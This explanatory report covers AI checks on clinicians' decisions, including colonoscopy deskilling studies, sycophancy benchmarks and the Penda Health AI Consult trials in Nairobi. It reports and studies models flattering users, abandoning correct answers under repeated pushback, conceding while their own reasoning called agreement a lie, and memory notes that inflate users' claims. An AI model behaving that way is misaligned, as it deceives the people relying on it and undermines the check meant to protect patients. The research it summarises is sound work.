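A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in Norway. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

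| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They still seemed to do better after losing it, but this difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The experienced doctors' results didn't change clearly in any phase.

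Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that stops using AI more than one that keeps it and occasionally has to work without it.

The two results could also differ for other reasons. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could miss a decline in finding the smallest ones. Its experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough for their own performance to decline. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes the results for that group less certain. The study also had no comparison group, and beginners would normally improve over two years, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

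A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster after the AI arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for doctors to have improved for other reasons. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that AI erodes clinicians' skill. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is weak, and the studies that found no deskilling have similar weaknesses.

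### Marks during the task and objections afterwards

AI can also teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI marks did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the two groups could easily have differed in talent or in their teachers. The effect may also depend on experience, because a mark may help a beginner learn what a subtle growth looks like, while an expert who already knows may just get less practice at searching.

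An AI check after the task should be better for learning than AI marks that appear during it. A colonoscopist may see a mark before noticing the growth, so the AI does some of the searching. With a check, the doctor does the whole task first, then learns of a possible mistake while the case is still fresh. The doctor keeps practising the search and gets corrections that might otherwise come months later or never.

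What the doctor learns depends on how accurate the flags are. If the AI misses 60% of a doctor's errors, the doctor gets no correction on those and may become more confident in the habits behind them. False alarms can also teach the wrong lesson. At the 16% precision in the earlier example, about five of every six flags are for something the doctor did correctly. Including the reasons for each flag would help the doctor tell which corrections to learn from.

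The doctor also has to keep making a real attempt. Someone who enters a rough answer and waits for the AI to flag problems is leaving the difficult part to it, like a colonoscopist who waits for the AI's marks. The check can then erode skill in the same way, even though the person still formally decides first.

Direct evidence about AI checks is limited. The fall in accepted MedGuard alerts fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that doctors learned to avoid obvious slips, and clinicians in the Nairobi clinics also seem to have learned from their AI's objections. But learning from correction doesn't always last. Baseball umpires adjusted their calls after the automated system overruled them, and these adjustments often faded by the next game. The Taichung study didn't test whether doctors prescribed better or worse once MedGuard was gone, and PRAIM didn't track radiologists' unaided reading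 as they got used to the safety net, so neither can show how the check affected skill.

A hospital could measure part of the change in its doctors' care and skill by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of their first decisions every few months. This would show whether the doctors were becoming more or less accurate. Counting the AI's flags wouldn't be enough, because doctors could be getting worse on the cases the AI misses. To tell carelessness from lost skill, the hospital could switch the check off for some doctors and tell them so. Errors due to carelessness should fall quickly, while errors due to lost skill would continue until the doctors had regained some practice.

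## How the AI can come to agree with whatever the person decides

A check can also fail because the AI stops objecting. Even if the doctor stays careful and willing to reconsider, an AI that approves whatever the doctor decides won't catch any mistakes.

Some AI checks largely avoid this problem. The software in the German breast-screening study scores each mammogram independently, so the radiologist's opinion can't influence the score. But a language model usually reads the person's decision, and often the reasons for it, before judging it, and language models are also prone to sycophancy.

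### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models 3,027 questions from people seeking personal advice and measured how often a clear answer endorsed what the person had done or wanted to do. Human advisers did so 39% of the time. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher, and even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human figure, according to a chart in The Decoder. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

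*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark from the same research group, also tests for subtler behaviour, such as accepting a doubtful premise or avoiding direct advice. *Your Second Opinion Agrees With You*, a blog post about asking AI to vet decisions, reports that 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than human advisers did. In one *ELEPHANT* test, described in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), the model is given each side's account of the same conflict in turn and counts as sycophantic if it absolves both people. This test doesn't require knowing who was right. A hospital could test an AI check similarly, by separately submitting two incompatible prescriptions for the same patient and seeing whether the AI approves both.

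### Why models flatter

People like flattering answers. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments in which 2,405 participants read or chatted with an AI about a personal conflict. Participants whose AI endorsed their behaviour rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality than participants whose AI didn't, and they trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they were right. In two of the experiments, their stated willingness to use the AI again was 13% higher.

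Developers train models partly by having people compare pairs of answers, then making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises the usual explanation of why this leads models to agree with users, which comes from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. Both the human raters and the models trained to imitate them rate agreeable answers above correct ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes, according to a Russian news report, *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026).

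Yang and colleagues doubt that ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after training on preferences. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

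This is good evidence that removing preference training wouldn't remove sycophancy. Ratings could still be part of the cause, because developers often use other models to write the example answers, and those models may have learned from ratings themselves. Leading companies also train their models differently from these small ones. The GPT-4o episode suggests that heavy use of ratings can make an existing tendency much worse.

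### When the user rejects a right answer

An AI check needs to stand by a correct objection when the person disputes it. SycEval, a common test of this, has a model answer a mathematical or medical question and then disputes the answer. *FIGS* (2026) describes the test's four levels of pressure: a plain contradiction, a claim to expertise, a supporting argument and a made-up citation. When Yang and colleagues ran a version of SycEval on the finished open models, the models abandoned between 43% and 68% of their right answers.

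Stronger models do better, but they differ widely. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up many bridges and roofs. In one test, a simulated student submitted a correct solution but insisted it was wrong because friends, a professor and the textbook all had a different answer. Depending on the model, the student's correct solution was rejected in 1.6% to 50% of the problems that the model had solved correctly itself.

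These students said their correct work was wrong, whereas an AI check has to withstand people who defend a mistake. Apostolakis and colleagues also didn't ask the models about the correct solutions neutrally, so the models may have rejected some of them for reasons other than sycophancy. When a student submitted a flawed solution and asked only whether it was correct, every model found the error at least 90% of the time. That is encouraging for AI checks, although the solutions were unusually neat and had only one error each.

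Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested what happens when a mistaken user keeps arguing. Another AI played the user and gave the model a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often, out of 100 questions, four models ended up asserting the user's false belief. The models' first answers were already wrong 2% to 8% of the time.

| Model | Gave way within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
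|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

These totals can only rise, so they don't prove that a model becomes easier to sway as the arguing continues. Gemini 3.1 Pro does seem to have become easier to sway, since it held out for five turns on 49 questions and then gave way on 42 of them in the next five. But GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on 20 of its 75 remaining questions in turns 6 to 10, and on only 7 of the 42 still remaining in the last five turns. It may have already given way on the questions where it was easiest to sway.

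Models often give in to a user even when their reasoning still contains the right answer. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12. Its written reasoning at that point described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply left out the correction. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the right position in 50% to 89% of the concessions they analysed. More medical knowledge alone wouldn't make such a model a reliable check.

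### Newer models

The best recent models are much harder to talk out of an answer they can verify. In the truss test, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 70.5% of the correct solutions that students disowned, Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 89.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5%. The share of problems the models could solve rose much less, from 92% to 95%.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found large improvements. The paper tested whether AI agents that keep notes on a user would later rely on a questionable claim the user had made. The failure rate fell from 71% with GPT-5.5 to 15% with GPT-6 Sol in one agent system, and from 53% to 13% in another.

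Gubailovsky describes a less encouraging Stanford study, which retested 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had almost disappeared from the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users. This result and the more encouraging ones could both be right, because a model can keep to a calculation when a user disputes it and still praise someone's plan too readily. An AI that checks drug doses may therefore have improved more than one that checks hiring or strategy, where there is often no clear right answer.

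A model's behaviour can also change after a hospital has tested it, so a good result at installation is not enough. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which examined how chatbots respond to users over 20-turn conversations, found that the same model service behaved in the opposite way two months later.

### Pressures on a continuous check

An AI that checks a person's decision sees that decision before judging it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested a similar situation by adding a user's wrong answer to each problem. The models' performance fell by an average of 7% to 34% relative to their usual scores, depending on how the researchers presented the answer. Some of the best models became highly vulnerable to the wrong answer when it came with a justification written by another model. A doctor who gives a persuasive reason for a bad prescription might therefore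 make the AI less likely to object.

It isn't clear whether a user's view sways a model more when it comes first than when it comes later. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, cite SycEval's finding that models agreed more often with a view in the original question than with a later rebuttal. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that, in SycEval's simplest prompts, the early objection named a particular answer and the later one didn't, so either timing or specificity could explain the result. This uncertainty matters less for an AI check, which nearly always receives a specific decision early.

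An AI that remembers its users may also drift towards their views. Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave models either a student's full conversations or a short profile drawn from them, and asked about ten conflicts in which the person asking had behaved badly. With the profile, the share of answers that found no fault with that person rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4. The full conversations raised it by only 12 and 2 points. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

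Summaries of earlier chats seem more dangerous than full transcripts. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found across five models that memory systems increased sycophancy more than giving the model the earlier chats did. A summary may keep the user's opinion but lose the reasons to doubt it. Mao and colleagues found that in 38.8% of runs, the agent's saved note stated the user's claim with more authority than the user had. For example, a doctor might override the AI's warning about a dose and write, "My patients usually tolerate this dose." If the AI saves this as "This dose is safe for this clinic's patients", it might not warn the doctor the next time the dose is dangerous.

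When Mao's agents had saved the user's claim, their later answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when they had not saved it. Part of this gap could arise because agents save the claims they find most convincing. But firmly telling one model not to save such claims lowered its failure rate to the level of runs with no saved note, which suggests that the notes themselves do harm.

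Each override also gives the AI a chance to back down. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that models became more likely to adopt a user's view over ten turns of rebuttals, especially when the user drew heavily on personal experience. But repeating a challenge was the least effective kind of pressure on all three models tested in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). In SPINE, emotional appeals were most strongly associated with backing down. A doctor who silently clicks "override" every day may therefore put less pressure on the AI than one who writes an angry explanation.

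Researchers have measured the effects of stated opinions, stored memory and repeated objections, but mostly with simulated users and within one or a few conversations. None of these experiments followed an AI as it checked the same professional's real decisions over months. An AI that starts each case afresh, with no record of earlier overrides, would avoid much of the risk from memory and repetition, but it would still see the person's decision before judging it.

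### When managers turn the check down

An organisation can suppress an AI's warnings even if the AI's judgements never change. Doctors notice false alarms more than misses, so managers who respond to doctors' complaints will tend to raise the threshold for flags or switch off whole categories of them.

In 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. Air traffic control there had a system that warned controllers about planes flying too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately switched off its alerts over most of the area to reduce nuisance alerts, which contributed to the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the system would otherwise have sounded about a minute before impact.

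Removing unpopular flags is especially risky because people resist correction most when they are confident, even if they are wrong. Suppose a doctor makes 200 errors in 10,000 prescriptions, and the AI correctly flags 180 of them and raises 98 false alarms. Of the 180 flagged errors, 120 are slips, and the doctor accepts 90% of those flags. The other 60 come from mistaken beliefs about certain drugs, and the doctor accepts only 20% of those flags. Half of the false alarms concern the same drugs, and the doctor accepts 8% of all false alarms.

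The manager sees that the doctor accepts only about 15% of flags about those drugs, and switches them off:

| | All flags | Without the unpopular category |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 278 | 169 |
| Share accepted | 46% | 66% |
| Wrong prescriptions after the check | 88 | 96 |

Acceptance rises sharply, but the number of wrong prescriptions also rises. About 55% of the flags the manager removed were right. The same thing can happen without a manager if developers retrain the AI to raise only the flags that doctors accept. The AI then learns to predict which flags doctors will accept, and stops flagging the mistakes they are least likely to notice on their own.

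### Telling sensible tuning from erosion

Removing flags can still be the right decision, depending on how many true flags disappear along with the false alarms.

In the earlier invented example of the AI with the adjusted threshold, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% removes 490 false alarms and loses 16 true flags, or about 31 false alarms removed for each true flag lost. Cutting it from 5% to 1% removes only about nine for each true flag lost. If missing an error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the first change is sensible but the second erodes the check, though doctors might welcome both equally.

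To find this ratio, a hospital needs reviewers other than the complaining doctors to judge a sample of the flags it plans to remove, without knowing which ones the doctors overrode. It should also decide beforehand how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing one error. Otherwise, it can raise the threshold a little after each round of complaints without anyone having to justify the total increase.

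A language model may come to agree with doctors more often even if nobody has changed a setting. To check for this, the hospital can keep a set of old cases with known errors and resubmit them every few months, both with and without the AI's stored notes on each doctor. If the AI flags an error without the notes but misses it with them, the notes are the likely cause. If it misses more errors than before even without the notes, the model itself has probably changed. The set should also include correct decisions. Otherwise, an AI that flagged more of everything would appear to have improved.

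### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules for how their models should disagree with people. Anthropic's constitution asks its Claude models to give honest opinions and point out when a course of action seems mistaken, while respecting the decision of the person they are working for. OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model shouldn't change its stance solely to agree with a user, and that it should push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's long-term interests but respect the user's final decision.

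These rules suit an AI check well, as long as respecting a decision doesn't mean endorsing it. Suppose a doctor overrides a flag without giving a reason. The AI can let the prescription through and still record its assessment that the dose is too high. If it replies that the doctor is right, it has dropped that assessment without new evidence.

It is harder to say how long the AI should defer. A doctor who overrides a flag has decided about one patient, but the AI might treat the decision as a preference to respect in every later case. That could be reasonable if the doctor has explained that the clinic uses a different guideline. If the doctor was just in a hurry, the AI should object again next time. The rules also describe what developers want, and SPINE shows that models can fall well short of that under pressure.

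### Training an AI to object too much

Developers could overcorrect and produce an AI that objects too often. Suppose a model flags 60% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones. After training that rewards disagreement, it flags 75% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. It now does better on a test of only wrong decisions. But when it checks a doctor who is wrong in 2% of decisions, false alarms rise from 196 to 980 per 10,000 decisions, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 38% to 13%. The model is also worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones (d′ falls from about 2.3 to 2.0).

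The truss test shows that a demand for criticism can produce false alarms. The student asked where the mistake was and told the model not to say that the work looked right. Taken together, the 13 models called about one in five correct solutions wrong. These overcritical answers were also sycophantic, since the student wanted the model to find a mistake. Instructing an AI check to always find something wrong could have a similar effect.

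*Your Second Opinion Agrees With You* argues for more objections, citing research in which decisions improved when someone was appointed to oppose them, even if the objections were wrong. That may be worthwhile for a company considering a merger, which can spend a day answering objections, but a doctor who writes 10,000 prescriptions a year can't do that for each one.

An AI that never backs down would be a poor check too. *FIGS* criticises SycEval for counting any change of answer towards its overall sycophancy rate, even when a model corrects a mistake after a valid challenge. Training a model to score well on that measure could make it keep wrong answers when it is validly challenged. If a doctor explains that the patient has taken the flagged drug safely for years, the AI should reconsider. A fair test would include some overrides with good reasons and others with none, and check that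 the AI withdraws its objection only when the reason is good.

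## An AI check in Nairobi clinics, with and without active management

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, began using an AI check in January 2025, and researchers have studied it twice. Managers coached clinicians to act on the AI's objections in the first study but added no such encouragement in the second. Both studies took place during ordinary visits in busy clinics.

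Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year. The officers treat patients of every age, usually without a specialist nearby. One officer, Vyonne Njeri, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

### The version that clinicians had to ask for

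Penda's first AI tool, introduced in February 2024, used a language model to comment on a case only when the clinician pressed a button in the patient's electronic record. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 258,106 visits and spoke to 42 staff. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, and Penda says it eventually reached about 60%. Staff were sceptical at first but came to trust the tool more with training and colleagues' support.

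Some clinicians asked for advice only on difficult cases and skipped it when they felt confident. This seriously weakens the check, because a clinician who is confident but wrong won't ask for advice.

Clinicians who did consult the AI tool often left their notes unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. The advice led to no change in the notes in 62% of these visits. The clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient in 547 visits, and the advice removed or reduced that risk in only 118 (22%). The AI gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 (58%).

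Clinicians therefore seem to have followed bad advice far more readily than good advice, though part of this gap may come from how the reviewers counted. The researchers later audited the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by doing nothing, so one who never changed a plan would appear to follow much of the bad advice and ignore all of the good.

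### Getting the timing and thresholds right

The new version, called AI Consult, runs without being asked. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record and moves on, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. This happens after the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the drugs. The response has one of three colours:

- Green is a tick, meaning the AI has no concerns.
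- Yellow is a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up about a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision as it is.

Robert Korom of Penda and his colleagues write in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that before choosing this design, they tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward.

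Checking earlier created a different problem, because the AI could assess notes the clinician was still writing. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, which could produce another red alert about the unfinished section. Engineers removed that trigger.

Penda sets the alert thresholds by giving the model written instructions and examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history triggered too many at first, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. Korom and colleagues say these alerts weren't unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians record a history. Penda therefore gave up some reasonable alerts so that clinicians would keep trusting the rest. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes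 another group that Penda removed, alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children. Nothing was lost by removing these, because Penda doesn't routinely take those readings.

The green tick was also added late. Without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. A tick is more reassuring than no response, but it can be wrong. Physicians who later reviewed the notes found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the AI's last response on treatment was green.

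### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its responses without showing them to the clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. OpenAI funded it and helped analyse the results, and staff of both OpenAI and Penda are among its authors.

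A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

These figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool, and treatment errors in about 57%. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that these unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported benefit. The physicians also saw only the notes, so they could count an error when a clinician asked the right question but didn't write down the answer. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the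 care. Errors in history-taking, which depend most on what the clinician writes down, fell the most, by 32%.

### When managers stepped in

Penda's managers followed a simpler measure, the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the AI's last response was red in at least one category. If a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, the software checks again and the alert usually turns yellow or green. If the clinician overrides the alert or never reads it, the visit stays red. The same rate could be calculated for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, because the software ran in shadow mode for them.

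In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians with the tool. The managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that clinicians were neglecting useful warnings. According to OpenAI's account, clinicians didn't yet realise how important red alerts were.

From March, Penda appointed a respected clinician in each clinic as a "peer champion", who explained the tool and coached colleagues. Training sessions covered real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Each clinician with the tool received their own left-in-red rate and their decile rank among colleagues, which surprised many of them. Managers also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

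Coaches also changed when clinicians wrote their notes. Some had been completing them after the patient had collected the drugs, so even if they agreed with an alert, they could do little about it.

| Share of visits | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, at first | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, after coaching began | 20% | 40% |
| Started in red, at first | 45% | 45–50% |
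| Started in red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Coaching probably helped, but during the first month engineers also adjusted the thresholds and fixed a fault that had delayed responses when many clinicians were using the system. Clinicians were also getting more practice. No group had the repaired software without the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects.

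### Fewer alerts in the first place

A visit "started in red" if the AI's first response in any category was red. The share of visits that started in red fell by ten percentage points among clinicians with the tool and stayed level among those without it, so clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid problems before the AI pointed them out.

This learning may explain much of the fall in the left-in-red rate. By the end, clinicians without the tool started 45–50% of visits in red and left 40% in red, a drop of 5 to 10 points as they completed their notes. Clinicians with the tool started 35% in red and left 20%, a drop of 15 points. Of the 20-point gap at the end of visits, 10 to 15 points already existed at the start, and the rest came from clinicians with the tool fixing more problems during the visit. This calculation is rough because a visit can also turn red later.

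It is less certain whether clinicians learned to treat patients better or to write notes that pass GPT-4o's checks. Their notes got longer, but so did the other group's. Physicians' ratings of the visits showed that the tool reduced treatment errors by 13%, while ratings by two OpenAI models showed reductions of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

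The colours were informative about treatment and diagnosis. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, depending on the AI's last response in that category.

| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |

Red alerts about tests, however, did not predict whether the physicians would find an error. The managers' score still counted these alerts, so a clinician could improve the score by ordering different tests without clearly improving the patient's care.

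The score also counted every unresolved red alert as a failure, even if the clinician was right to override it. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. When managers rank clinicians by how many alerts they leave unresolved, a clinician who gives in to a false alarm ranks better than one who correctly rejects it. Coaching based on such rankings could therefore reduce neglect of alerts by encouraging automation bias. The physicians' ratings are somewhat reassuring, because no kind of mistake they recorded was more common with the tool.

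### Who responded to coaching

The coaching worked best on clinicians who were already responsive. At the tenth percentile, among those who left the fewest alerts unresolved, the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. The middle of the range also improved considerably. But at the 90th percentile, among those who left the most unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

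Only 57 clinicians had the tool, so the least responsive tenth was about six people, and a few unusual weeks could explain the change. The change still matters to a manager because the average can keep improving while the clinicians who most need the check stop using it.

Responding to alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, which adds more than an hour for every 20 patients. In the survey at the end of the study, all 36 clinicians with the tool who replied said it improved their care, although some complained of alert fatigue. The 21 who didn't reply may have been less enthusiastic.

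### Warnings that didn't prevent harm

Penda's staff filed 12 reports of harm or possible harm to patients during the study. Reviewers then checked the output the AI had produced, or would have produced, in each case.

| What the AI did | Reports with the tool | Reports without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a warning that might have helped | 3 | 3 |
| Failed to raise a useful warning | 3 | 0 |
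| Could not have helped, often because the notes lacked the details | 1 | 2 |

In the three cases without the tool, the clinicians couldn't see its warnings. One of the patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The warnings in that case had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

In the three cases with the tool, clinicians either didn't see the warnings or didn't act on them. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The AI had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. The clinician may therefore have missed the alerts because of a software fault, rather than deciding to ignore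 them.

The AI failed to flag, for example, a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy and a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician had overlooked. The reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm. But 12 reports are too few to show whether the tool made patients safer, and staff probably didn't report every error.

### A randomised trial without added incentives

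In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial focused mainly on patient outcomes, in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Penda's usual audits and feedback continued, but nobody added incentives to use the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial.

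The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

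The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups saw patients in different places. At the Pipeline clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 90 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 585. At Kawangware the numbers were 329 and 24. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool | Share of tool group's patients | Share of other group's patients |
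|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 3% | 4% | 60% | 30% |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 0.75% | 1% | 40% | 70% |
| Both clinics together | 2.1% | 1.9% | 100% | 100% |

The tool prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, but the group with the tool has more failures overall because it includes more of the sicker patients. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, though it depends on the statistical model. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

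### How clinicians treated red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the AI's advice to be safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%, with the rest neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

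In the panel's view, most of the 805 responses that fell short of full compliance were mistakes. The panel called 716 responses unjustified. Even if these included all 195 cases where clinicians fully followed the advice, the other 521 would be cases where they followed it only partly or not at all. So between 65% and 89% of the 805 responses were unjustified.

This is much stronger evidence of neglect than a high override rate, because someone judged whether the clinicians had good reasons. But the 91.8% figure doesn't measure the tool's precision, because advice can be appropriate without revealing an error. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time. A clinician in a hurry might reasonably follow only part of such advice, although the panel often disagreed.

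### Why better notes didn't produce a clear benefit for patients

The panel also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for notes written with the tool as for those written without it, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Several things might explain why the better ratings were not matched by fewer treatment failures.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The group without the tool had 94 failures. A 13% reduction, like the one in treatment errors in the first study, would mean about 82 failures in a group of the same size, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 12. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

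The notes may also have improved more than the care did. The software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a good treatment plan there could partly be the AI's work. Clinicians with the tool correctly gave or withheld antibiotics for 42% of patients with a temperature of 38°C or more, compared with 46% for clinicians without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial also found no clear improvement in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

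Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home and the cold had cleared up, his treatment might well have counted as a success in the trial.

Patients' reactions can even make worse care look better. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic they didn't need, so a clinician who rightly refuses one could have more patients come back dissatisfied.

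Good advice helps only if clinicians use it. *From model failure to system harm* cites both the trial and the earlier review of on-request advice to argue that researchers should separately track what the AI recommends, what clinicians do about it and what happens to patients. AI Consult's good advice, its patchy uptake and its uncertain effect on patients would then be three separate findings.

### Coaching and the difference between the studies

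The two studies of AI Consult measured success differently, and where they measured similar things, their results were similar. They therefore don't show that AI Consult worked with coaching and failed without it.

| | First study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Coaching, champions and personal scores from March | No added incentives |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
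| Quality of notes | Better with the tool | Better with the tool |
| Patients' results | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failed for 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
| Median length of visit | 16.4 minutes with the tool, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |

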